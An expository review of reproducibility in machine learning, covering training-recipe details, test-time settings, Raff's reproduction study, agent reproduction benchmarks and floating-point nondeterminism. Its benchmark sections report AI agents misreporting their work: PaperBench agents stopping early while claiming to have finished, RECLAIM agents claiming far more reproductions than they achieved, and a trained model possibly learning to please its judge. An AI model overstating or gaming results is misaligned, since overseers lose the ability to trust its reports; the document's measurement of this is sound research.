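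Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes to a 1.2-billion-parameter model, scoring each on twelve language tests. Only two changes beat the baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. With one of them, HybridNorm, training then failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

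The title is somewhat more pessimistic than the data. Seven candidates that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline finished training at the larger size, and all seven scored above the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Three baseline runs at the smaller size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. All seven comparisons rely on a single baseline run at the larger size, so if that run scored low by chance, every gain would be inflated, but chance would have to lower its score by an unusually large amount to explain the gains.

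A shared codebase can also leave out a detail that a method needs. Zhao and colleagues tested HyperConnections, which gives a network several parallel channels between layers, without the mixing of channels at each layer's input, because their code couldn't accommodate that part of the original design. This version scored two points below the baseline and broke down at the larger size. The inventors had reported success with the full design in a much larger model. We can't tell from this experiment whether the poor results came from the method itself or from the omission.

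When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on another manufacturer's chips, its average accuracy barely changed, from 48.20% to 48.21%, although scores on individual tests moved by up to 2.5 points.

### An old network with a new recipe

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture and changed the recipe, the reverse of what Narang and colleagues did. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, was still the usual baseline for new designs. Its original recipe makes 90 passes over ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and gives 75.3% accuracy on the validation images. The version in the PyTorch library gets 76.1%.

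Their longest recipe reaches 80.4%. It makes 600 passes over the training data, uses batches of 2,048 images instead of 256, replaces the optimiser and the loss, and distorts and blends the training images much more heavily. The network is PyTorch's version, which moves one operation within each block of the 2015 design. The fair baseline is therefore that version's 76.1%, which makes the gain 4.3 points. Across 100 runs of a shorter recipe with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so chance can't explain a gain of this size.

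The researchers also changed ingredients of a 300-pass recipe. Each row below differs from the first in one ingredient.

| Version of the 300-pass recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As chosen | 79.85% |
| No random skipping of layers during training | 79.79% |
| Weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of 0.03, not 0.02 | 79.73% |
| Only one distorted copy of each image in a batch, not several | 79.57% |
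| Standard cross-entropy loss | 79.18% |
| Learning rate of 0.002, not 0.005 | 78.24% |

Someone guessing these settings would lose 1.6 points by choosing the lower learning rate and nothing measurable by leaving out the random skipping. Papers can't always leave the skipping unstated, though, because it adds 0.44 points to the 600-pass recipe and takes 0.49 points off a 100-pass one. Whether a detail matters depends on the rest of the recipe, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of details that are safe to omit.

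The training recipe can change which of two architectures scores higher. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 scores higher with the first recipe, 79.9% to 79.6%, but lower with the second, 79.2% to 80.4%. So when a paper compared its new architecture with a ResNet-50 at 76.1%, part of the difference came from several years of progress in recipes.

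### From 30 to 50 points on a mathematics contest

Unstated details began to matter more when companies started describing their best systems only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a language model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, and reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a plain implementation of the published algorithm on the same model and got 30%, a shortfall of about five questions on the 30-question test.

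The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a relative of PPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in these experiments. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward R of 1 or −1. The advantage of answer i is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of an answer gets this same advantage, and training then adjusts the token's probability with PPO's clipped ratio.

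Yu and colleagues made four changes. Their results have five steps because one change has two parts. Each row also includes all the changes above it.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42 | +1 |
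| Use only questions with mixed results | 50 | +8 |

Two of the steps deal with overlong answers. Training has to cap answer length, and by default an answer that hits the cap gets a bad reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues first left such answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their final formula has no term for leaving out truncated answers, so a reader would have to check the released code to see whether the finished system still leaves them out.

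The higher clipping limit addresses a loss of variety, in which the model's 16 answers to a question become nearly identical. With the usual ε of 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts a given round at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unusual continuations therefore become more likely only slowly. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. A token that gained exactly the permitted amount in every round would need 22 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

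The last step deals with questions that are too easy or too hard. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, each answer's reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. This happens to more of each batch as the model improves. The new version keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of questions that each have both right and wrong answers.

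The gains in the table depend on the order in which the changes were added. The last change added 8 points to a system that already had the other four, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the effect of chance in the answers, but they report no error bars or repeated training runs, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that a change helped. The total rise from 30 to 50 is much harder to attribute to chance.

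They suspect, probably correctly, that DeepSeek's report left out critical details, and they note that other groups had similar trouble. But the four changes are their own solutions, and the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek used any of them. They also trained on their own collection of 17,000 questions, so some of the original 17-point gap may come from the data. They did establish that the published algorithm is compatible with results at least 20 points apart, even when a competent team uses it with the same starting model.

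### Two ways to average a loss

The change that added one point shows how easily a description can cover two different computations. Suppose that a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, and that the recipe says to average the loss. A programmer could average within each answer and then across the two answers:

L = ½ [(1/10) Σ (losses in the short answer) + (1/1,000) Σ (losses in the long answer)]

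Each token of the short answer then has a weight of 1/20, or 0.05, and each token of the long one has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Alternatively, the programmer could add up all the losses and divide by the number of tokens:

L = (1/1,010) Σ (losses in both answers)

Every token now has a weight of about 0.00099, so the short answer's share of the total weight falls from a half to about 1%. The phrase "average the loss" could describe either this weighting or the previous one.

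GRPO's published formula specifies averaging within each answer first, so Yu and colleagues changed a stated detail. They objected that this gives tokens in long answers too little weight, so the model learns little from good long answers and training hardly discourages gibberish or repetition in bad ones. Their model's answers also grew longer in an unhealthy way under this average. They report that averaging over all tokens together made training steadier, which they value more than the extra point.

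Batch sizes can be just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues use 512 questions per round, with 16 answers to each, and a "mini-batch" of 512. The second 512 must count answers, because they also mention 16 updates per round, and 512 × 16 answers split across 16 updates is 512 answers per update. Without the number of updates, a reader might take the mini-batch to be 512 questions and make only one update per round.

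### Settings at test time

Undisclosed settings affect a model's test results as well as its training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the test settings behind published results for 21 reasoning models. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. They list no settings for one model. In their own experiments with nine models, changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15%, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, moved it by up to 8%.

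A researcher who tests a new model under favorable settings but takes the baseline's score from another source can report an improvement that training didn't produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, all from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Under common settings, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the variation in the starting model's score across random seeds.

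They found that reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without such training in reasoning, and that one system, Open-Reasoner-Zero, held up consistently, so they don't conclude that it fails in general. DAPO also starts from a plain pretrained model, and its rise of 20 points under one test procedure is stronger evidence than a gain of a few points over a baseline taken from another report. Its comparison with DeepSeek is less secure, because the 47 comes from DeepSeek's own report.

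### Which details belong to a method

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish details that deliberately change what the algorithm computes, such as their nine additions, from details that aren't meant to, such as the choice between two programming libraries. Details that change the computation belong in the recipe. The others are usually harmless, although rounding, or a mismatch between the software that trains a model and the software that generates its answers, can sometimes make them matter too. This distinction is more usable than the conclusion *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws from the PPO studies, that "the implementation is part of the algorithm." Taken literally, that would make every repository a separate algorithm, and nobody could say that two groups had used the same one.

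Some researchers would not worry about most of these omissions. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should work without delicate tuning. On this view, a result that depends on a setting in an appendix was never a general finding, and discovering that it fails elsewhere is how science should work.

This is a good reply to a claim such as "this kind of attention is better". In support, Narang and colleagues argue that if tuning were the problem, at least a few of their variants should have happened to work well with the fixed settings. This argument is less convincing, because the settings came from earlier work on a model much like their baseline and so favored the baseline. The reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S shows how much a recipe tuned for one model can affect a comparison.

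The reply fits PPO less well. The additions in PPO's code also raised TRPO's reward on all three tasks, so they were a fairly general improvement, and the mistake was to credit it to clipping. Anyone who had dismissed PPO's lead as a fragile result would have rejected a real discovery along with the wrong explanation.

The reply also doesn't apply when someone wants to rebuild or check a particular system, such as the model behind DeepSeek's 47%. For that purpose, a detail belongs in the recipe if a competent reader might reasonably choose differently and the choice would change the result by more than the ordinary variation between runs. Authors often can't tell in advance which details those are, as the random skipping of layers shows, and Wightman and colleagues call it unrealistic to test every choice for statistical significance. Writing down a setting takes almost no effort by comparison.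 It makes sense for authors to publish the complete configuration by default and reserve such tests for the few details to which they attribute the result.

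## Rebuilding a system from its paper

A missing detail may change a result, but a skilled reader can sometimes infer it. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, had spent years implementing other people's algorithms, mostly for his own software library. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reviewed 255 papers that he had tried to implement without looking at the authors' code. He had succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%.

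### Raff's 255 papers

The papers Raff tried to reproduce date from 1984 to 2017, and each proposes at least one new algorithm. He counted a paper as reproduced if code he had written himself confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was fairly lenient about what confirmed a claim. If a paper reported a speedup of 700 times and he measured 300, he accepted the claim because both numbers have the same order of magnitude. If a paper ranked its method against others, about 90% of the rankings had to hold. As a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged results such as generated images by eye.

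This is close to requiring the same scientific conclusion, so someone who needs to reproduce the published numbers should expect to fail more often than Raff did.

He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was related to success. Ten were, at the usual 5% level.

| Feature | Success was more likely with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | fewer readings before the code was complete | 10⁻²⁴ |
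| Emphasis | experiments, or a mix of theory and experiments | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Authors' reply | an answer to Raff's questions | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters | values or search method stated | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Difficulty | a shorter program | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Computing needed | a graphics processor rather than a cluster | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pseudocode | none, or a detailed version | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Topic | deep learning or search | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
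| Equations per page | fewer | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | more | 0.010 |

Even if no feature mattered, about one of the 26 tests would pass by chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, all but the last two of the ten rows would still pass.

Readability has by far the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. Raff graded it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought his implementation was complete, and he reproduced all 45 papers that took one reading. But the grade depends partly on how well the attempt was going, so it would be hard to use as a forecast.

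Some papers give their pseudocode as a terse list of steps that refers to other sections for the details. Of the 57 papers with such a list, 29 took at least six readings, compared with 22 of the 79 papers without pseudocode. Clear prose seems to work better than a list that makes the reader flip between sections.

Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He couldn't tell whether the cause was the software, the organisation of the cluster or missing details. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to rebuild a large language model, since training one takes a very large cluster.

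### When the authors answer

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't.

Raff reproduced 23 of the 50 papers whose authors he contacted (46%) and 139 of the other 205 (68%), so the 50 were probably harder. Of the 23 successes, 22 came after an author replied. The replies may have supplied the details he lacked, but Raff points out that a reply may also have motivated him to keep going, and authors who answer their email may also write more careful papers. If none of those 22 attempts would have succeeded without a reply, the paper alone was enough in only 140 of 255 cases, or 55%.

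All of these numbers come from one person, Raff, who chose papers that interested him. Some described famous methods that other people had already explained in lecture notes. He failed to reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers, which he attributes to his own background. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay on the study, he calls his success rate a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he didn't. That seems too optimistic, because the famous methods raised his rate and a random sample of papers might well have produced a lower one.

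One reproduction took him four and a half years of occasional work, so a failure in his data may only be an attempt he hadn't finished. He suggests asking how long a given person with given tools would take to reproduce a paper, rather than sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible.

### PaperBench

AI agents can attempt far more reproductions than Raff could, under conditions that someone else controls. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asked them to write all the code for the main experiments from scratch. The agents could browse the internet but couldn't open the authors' repositories. Each agent had to submit a script to regenerate the results. The researchers then ran the script on a fresh machine, so that the agent got no credit for numbers it had typed in.

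One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, the list of small requirements that Liu and colleagues later compared with the papers' text. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. A language model judges each requirement as pass or fail, and the score is a weighted average of these judgments. An agent that scores 20% has met about a fifth of the requirements by weight, but may not have reproduced any of the papers.

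The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option of stopping and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking of the models depended on how the agents were set up. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the researchers had allowed them 12 hours.

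Besides the paper, Starace and colleagues gave the agents a page of clarifications from the original authors, much like the replies that helped Raff. The scores would presumably have been lower without these clarifications.

Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning also attempted four of the papers, three to a paper. After a week, only the best of the three on each paper continued. On the three papers with complete data, these people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The model led for the first several hours but barely improved after the first hour. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, who could use AI assistants and whose figure comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's seems to be an average. Even with these advantages and the authors' clarifications, these selected experts met fewer than half of the requirements.

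PaperBench also has a cheaper mode, Code-Dev, which skips running the code and has the judge grade only whether it looks right. The same o1 agent scored 43.4% in this mode and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.48. A very high Code-Dev score would show that a model can write plausible implementations, but it couldn't replace a score on the full benchmark.

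These models are long out of date. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, tests ten newer combinations of model and software, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its 93 tasks come mostly from other sciences, such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry, so its scores don't replace the 21.0% figure. Average scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. The best agent passed 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks, and on 71 tasks no agent passed it. An expert had completed every task before it entered the benchmark, so the failures can't be due to papers that are impossible to reproduce. Agents often built a reasonable model and ran it, but failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim.

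### RECLAIM

PaperBench withholds the authors' code from everyone. In practice, some authors release everything, others nothing, and many only part of what a reader needs. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released and gave agents exactly that material.

For each paper, the researchers decided in advance which single number the agent had to reproduce and how close it had to come. They chose the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a paper on adapting a model that connects images and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on one set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, the links and the target, but had to work out which settings produced the target result. It also had a fixed amount of time on graphics processors.

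Four agents each attempted every paper once. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from the logs and saved outputs, and was instructed to treat each agent's final report as unverified. It agreed fairly well with human graders on whether a run had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement).

| Authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
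| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) | 9 (27%) |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 4 (12%) | 5 (15%), by Muse Spark 1.2 |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Every agent did worst on the papers without code, where 13 of 132 attempts succeeded.

Each row of the table contains different papers, so the differences between rows can't be attributed to missing code alone. Authors who release no code may work on harder problems or describe their methods less fully. The rows also contain few papers. For DeepSeek's agent, the difference between the first and last rows is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the difference between the first and second. A better test would hide the code for the papers in the first row and have the same agents try again.

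The models may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate the first two rows. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The strongest models might do considerably better, so the 41% applies to the four models tested and is weak evidence of the limit of what agents can do.

The equal rows also don't reflect how common each situation is. Among the NeurIPS papers that the researchers could classify, 33% had code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% lacked code. Weighting DeepSeek's results by these shares gives about 30%. That is probably still too high, because the benchmark leaves out experiments that need more than 96 hours on one high-end processor.

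### Why the agents failed

The average failed attempt used only 29% of its computing allowance, so lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually made such a check before using computing time on it. This is an easy precaution for people too. If a paper gives the loss of a baseline or the size of a network, a newcomer can confirm that first and will then have fewer places to look for the error if the final number is wrong.

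In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so some of the misses may come from ordinary variation between runs or from different hardware. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the overall success rate from 18% to 37%, so most attempts would still have failed.

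Some failures began with released material that disagreed with the paper. For seven papers, the published model's description or configuration file gives a different setting. An agent that downloads the weights and trusts that file can measure the wrong thing. Stronger agents made this mistake about as often as weaker ones.

The agents were also poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions in total, but the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and achieved 10, while DeepSeek's agent claimed 19 and achieved 27. An auditor who gives this work to an agent would need to inspect the logs, since the agent could overstate or understate its success.

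### Rerunning code that works

Agents do far better when someone has already confirmed that the code works. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent gets the repository for a published paper, installs what it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% using Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected errors in the automatic grading. The benchmark's maintainers at Princeton then declared it solved.

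The same model had scored at most 42.2% in its other leaderboard entries. Much of the gain therefore came from better software around the model, and nearly 18 points came from grading its answers correctly. A low score on any of these benchmarks may be partly due to similar problems with the software or the grading.

CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results can be regenerated from the code, as Salunkhe and colleagues point out. RECLAIM's researchers checked that the material was available, but not that it would reproduce the reported number on their machines. This explains part of the gap between the 95.5% on CORE-Bench and the 41% on RECLAIM, though the two figures also come from different models. Without CORE-Bench's filter, reruns often fail even when people do them. *ReproBridge*'s team confirmed about 70% of the individual results they tried to rerun. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness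 of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with a quarter of them.

### 6,816 attempts in 19 days

In the summer of 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to try to reproduce every paper accepted to that year's ICML. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for agents, explains that many papers come without code or have claims that are hard to reproduce. Participants published logbooks of their experiments and failures for each claim, and an automated judge checked them. Hugging Face (2026) offered processor time and prizes, including one for the best falsification.

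Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers but counted only 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that someone had falsified or contested.

That last figure is not an error rate for the conference. People who reviewed the supposed falsifications found that some were wrong, and many other attempts were inconclusive because material was missing or the agent had tested a claim only on a small scale. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so RECLAIM's single attempt per paper looks like weak evidence about any one paper, though it can still support a comparison of averages.

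The confirmed problems are more informative than the totals. One paper's code used a different loss function from the one in its theory. In another, the padding added to short texts distorted the evaluation. A third had a flawed theorem. Some claims held in the short experiments that agents tend to run but failed in longer ones, and only people noticed that the agents had stopped too soon.

Small-scale tests are also central to Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). An agent sees a paper with one graph removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the graph. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent must run the most faithful smaller version. Another AI agent judges the attempt by averaging five scores, which cover the graph, the claim,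 the experiment, the use of computing power and honesty.

Falck and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding agent on such tasks. A judge built on GPT-5.5 scored Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from papers on AI for science, a field it hadn't trained on. The same judge supplied the training rewards, so Faraday may have learned to produce what that judge scores highly, though human experts tended to agree with the judge when it scored Faraday higher. A good score means that Faraday produced a sensible small experiment whose results point the same way as the original's. It doesn't show whether a full-scale run would reproduce the published numbers.

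### Should authors have to release their code?

Raff and Chris Drummond, whose 2009 argument he builds on, think that reproducing a result without the authors' code tests an idea better than rerunning that code. A paper is supposed to distil what its authors learned. If nobody can get the result from the paper, it may have missed whatever produced that result, according to the Gradient essay. Rerunning the code would also repeat any bugs in it.

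Advocates of releasing code answer that only the code shows what the authors did. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their repositories. It found code for 87, reported 609 discrepancies and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged only two wrong and another ten trivial. Most of the discrepancies involved missing code or code that didn't match the paper's description. A reader with only the paper could not have found them, and someone who reproduced the result with new code would still not know whether the original experiment matched its description.

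The figure of 87% is far higher than Hicsonmez and colleagues' estimate that only about half of NeurIPS 2025 papers had training or test code, but the two counts differ in scope. Iversen and colleagues sampled only empirical papers and counted any code they could retrieve, while Hicsonmez and colleagues covered all papers and relied on links in the PDF. Complete releases are rare by either count. Only 8% of papers had code that the auditing system could find for every result it traced.

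The same discrepancies also support Raff's side. If the code differs from the paper's description, rerunning it may reproduce the reported number and lend support to a false explanation. Of RECLAIM's 73 successes, 58 came from running the authors' own code. These confirm that the code produces the number, but they are weak evidence that the method in the paper is responsible for it. The other side can reply that this is a reason to read the code as well as run it, which also requires its release.

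Raff also found no significant relationship between releasing code and independent reproducibility. He never looked at the code before he had reproduced a paper, so his data can only show whether authors who release code write more complete papers, not whether the code itself helps. Apparently their papers are no more complete, or not by enough to notice. He suggests that authors who care about reproduction may both release code and explain more, while others may explain less because the code is there, and that these tendencies might cancel out. He supports releasing code and objects only to treating it as enough.

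Failures are a harder problem for Raff's position, because a failed attempt from the paper alone is poor grounds for an accusation. Suppose that one result in ten is false, that false results never reproduce, and that sound ones fail about as often as papers in general did in these studies. If an agent fails on 88% of papers without code, as DeepSeek's did, a failure raises the chance that the result is false only from 10% to 11%. A failure by Raff, who failed with 36.5% of papers, would raise it to 23%, or to about 42% if the authors had answered his questions. These figures are rough. When the *DAPO* team first got a low score with DeepSeek's recipe, for instance, nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether the recipe, the data or the original claim explained it.

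As Donoho argued, when a reproduction's results differ from the original's, released code lets people find the cause by comparing the two programs. A conference could therefore require code and still give separate credit to people who reproduce results without it. NeurIPS has taken a step toward giving such credit. Its *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official track of the conference, open to careful reproductions whether or not they confirm the original claims.

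## Why the same recipe and seed can give different weights

Someone can rerun released code with the original data and seed, on the same kind of machine, and still get different weights. The seed doesn't fix the order in which the processors add numbers, and in computer arithmetic that order can change the total.

### Rounding makes order matter

Computers store a network's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and others hold the mantissa, its significant digits. The usual 16-bit format for training language models, bfloat16, stores 7 mantissa bits after an implied leading 1. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers between 256 and 512.

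A program that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right first gets 257, which bfloat16 can't hold. Since 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, the standard rule picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first avoids the problem:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

If the list includes one more 1, the exact total is 259, but adding the four numbers in three ways gives three different answers, none of which is 259.

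| How the program adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|
| One processor, left to right | 256 |
| Two processors add one half each, then combine | 258 |
| One processor, right to left | 260 |

Real programs commonly keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which makes these errors much smaller. But that format has only 24 significant binary digits, so the same thing happens at 16,777,216 instead of 256.

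The same additions in the same order on the same hardware give the same bits every time, so two runs can diverge only if something changes the order of the additions or the way the hardware carries them out.

### What changes the order

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that work at once. A kernel is a small program that does one job on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Each number in the product is a long sum, and a kernel may split that sum among several cores and then add up their partial totals.

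One fast way to combine them is atomic addition, in which each core adds its partial total to a shared one as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every partial total is added, but not in what order, so the result can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, points out that atomic additions are rarer than many people assume. A language model's forward pass, which computes its output, typically contains none. The main exception in language models is the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients used in training.

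In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much varying the order of addition changes the result of a single backward pass. They repeated the pass ten times on the same inputs and recorded the largest absolute difference from a reference result. It averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. With a fixed order of addition, the difference was exactly zero.

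Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, even without atomic additions. A large batch has enough rows to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software often switches to a kernel that splits each sum across cores. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. This is an extreme example, because the products in each sum are as large as a million and mostly cancel out.

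The number of GPUs also affects the result when a system splits each layer's weights across them, as many do. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. In some layers, each GPU adds up its share of a sum, and the GPUs then add their totals together. Going from two GPUs to four regroups the additions, as going from one processor to two did in the table above.

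Finally, the order of addition depends on the kernel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to settings such as the size of the block of numbers that the cores handle together. Engineers choose these settings for speed, often with an autotuner that times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Two versions can do the same mathematics but return different bits. NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, uses an unpublished rule to pick a kernel based on the matrix's dimensions. A paper could therefore list every hyperparameter without specifying the order of addition.

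### From a rounding error to a different network

A difference in the fourth decimal place sounds harmless, and in a single calculation it usually is. Training, however, feeds the result of each step into the next. Suppose that two runs' weights differ by a small amount δ in some direction, and that the loss has curvature λ there, meaning that its slope changes at the rate λ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns the difference into

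δ′ = (1 − ηλ)δ

If the loss curves gently upward, the factor is below 1 and the runs move closer together. If it curves downward, λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the difference grows. It also grows if λ is greater than 2/η, because both runs then overshoot. At 1% growth per step, a difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches 1 after about 1,620 steps. Real networks have millions of directions and the curvature keeps changing, so this formula explains how a difference can grow but doesn't predict by how much.

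Experiments have found that small differences grow large during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in a network's initial weights and got very different final weights. Different sources of randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, had similar effects on how much the trained networks varied. They concluded that this variation depends more on the instability of training than on the source of the first difference.

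Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. Two reruns from a checkpoint saved after the early phase should therefore stay closer together than two that start from the beginning.

*DASH* measures only a single backward pass, so its results show the size of the initial difference, not how far apart the trained models end up. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which runs that differed only by effects this small produced meaningfully different models, with different predictions on individual examples.

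Training a language model on its own answers can amplify differences in a second way. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer the same 350 requests twice, once one at a time and once in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens of an answer usually matched. After the first mismatch, most answers differed again almost immediately, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, the altered answer enters the training batch and may earn a different reward, so a rounding error changes the training data.

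### When training and sampling software disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a fast inference engine to generate answers and a separate training program to score them and update the weights. Both programs start from the same weights, but they use different kernels and often different numbers of GPUs, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Call the training program's probabilities π and the inference engine's μ. The usual formula for the update assumes that the answers come from π:

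average over answers from π of R ∇log π

where R is an answer's reward. In practice the answers come from μ, so the program computes

average over answers from μ of R ∇log π

which is biased whenever the two differ. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A tiny change in a probability can send a token to a different expert entirely.

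The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio π/μ. This removes the bias, but the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens would get a weight of 2.7 and one of 10,000 tokens a weight of about 22,000. In practice the errors partly cancel, but long answers can still dominate an update. Researchers therefore cap the ratio or discard answers above a limit, which brings back some of the bias.

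Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, raise two further objections to these corrections. Existing versions need an extra forward pass in the training program, which by their estimate adds about 25% to the computation for training. Corrected training also still tunes the weights for π, although users will get answers from μ.

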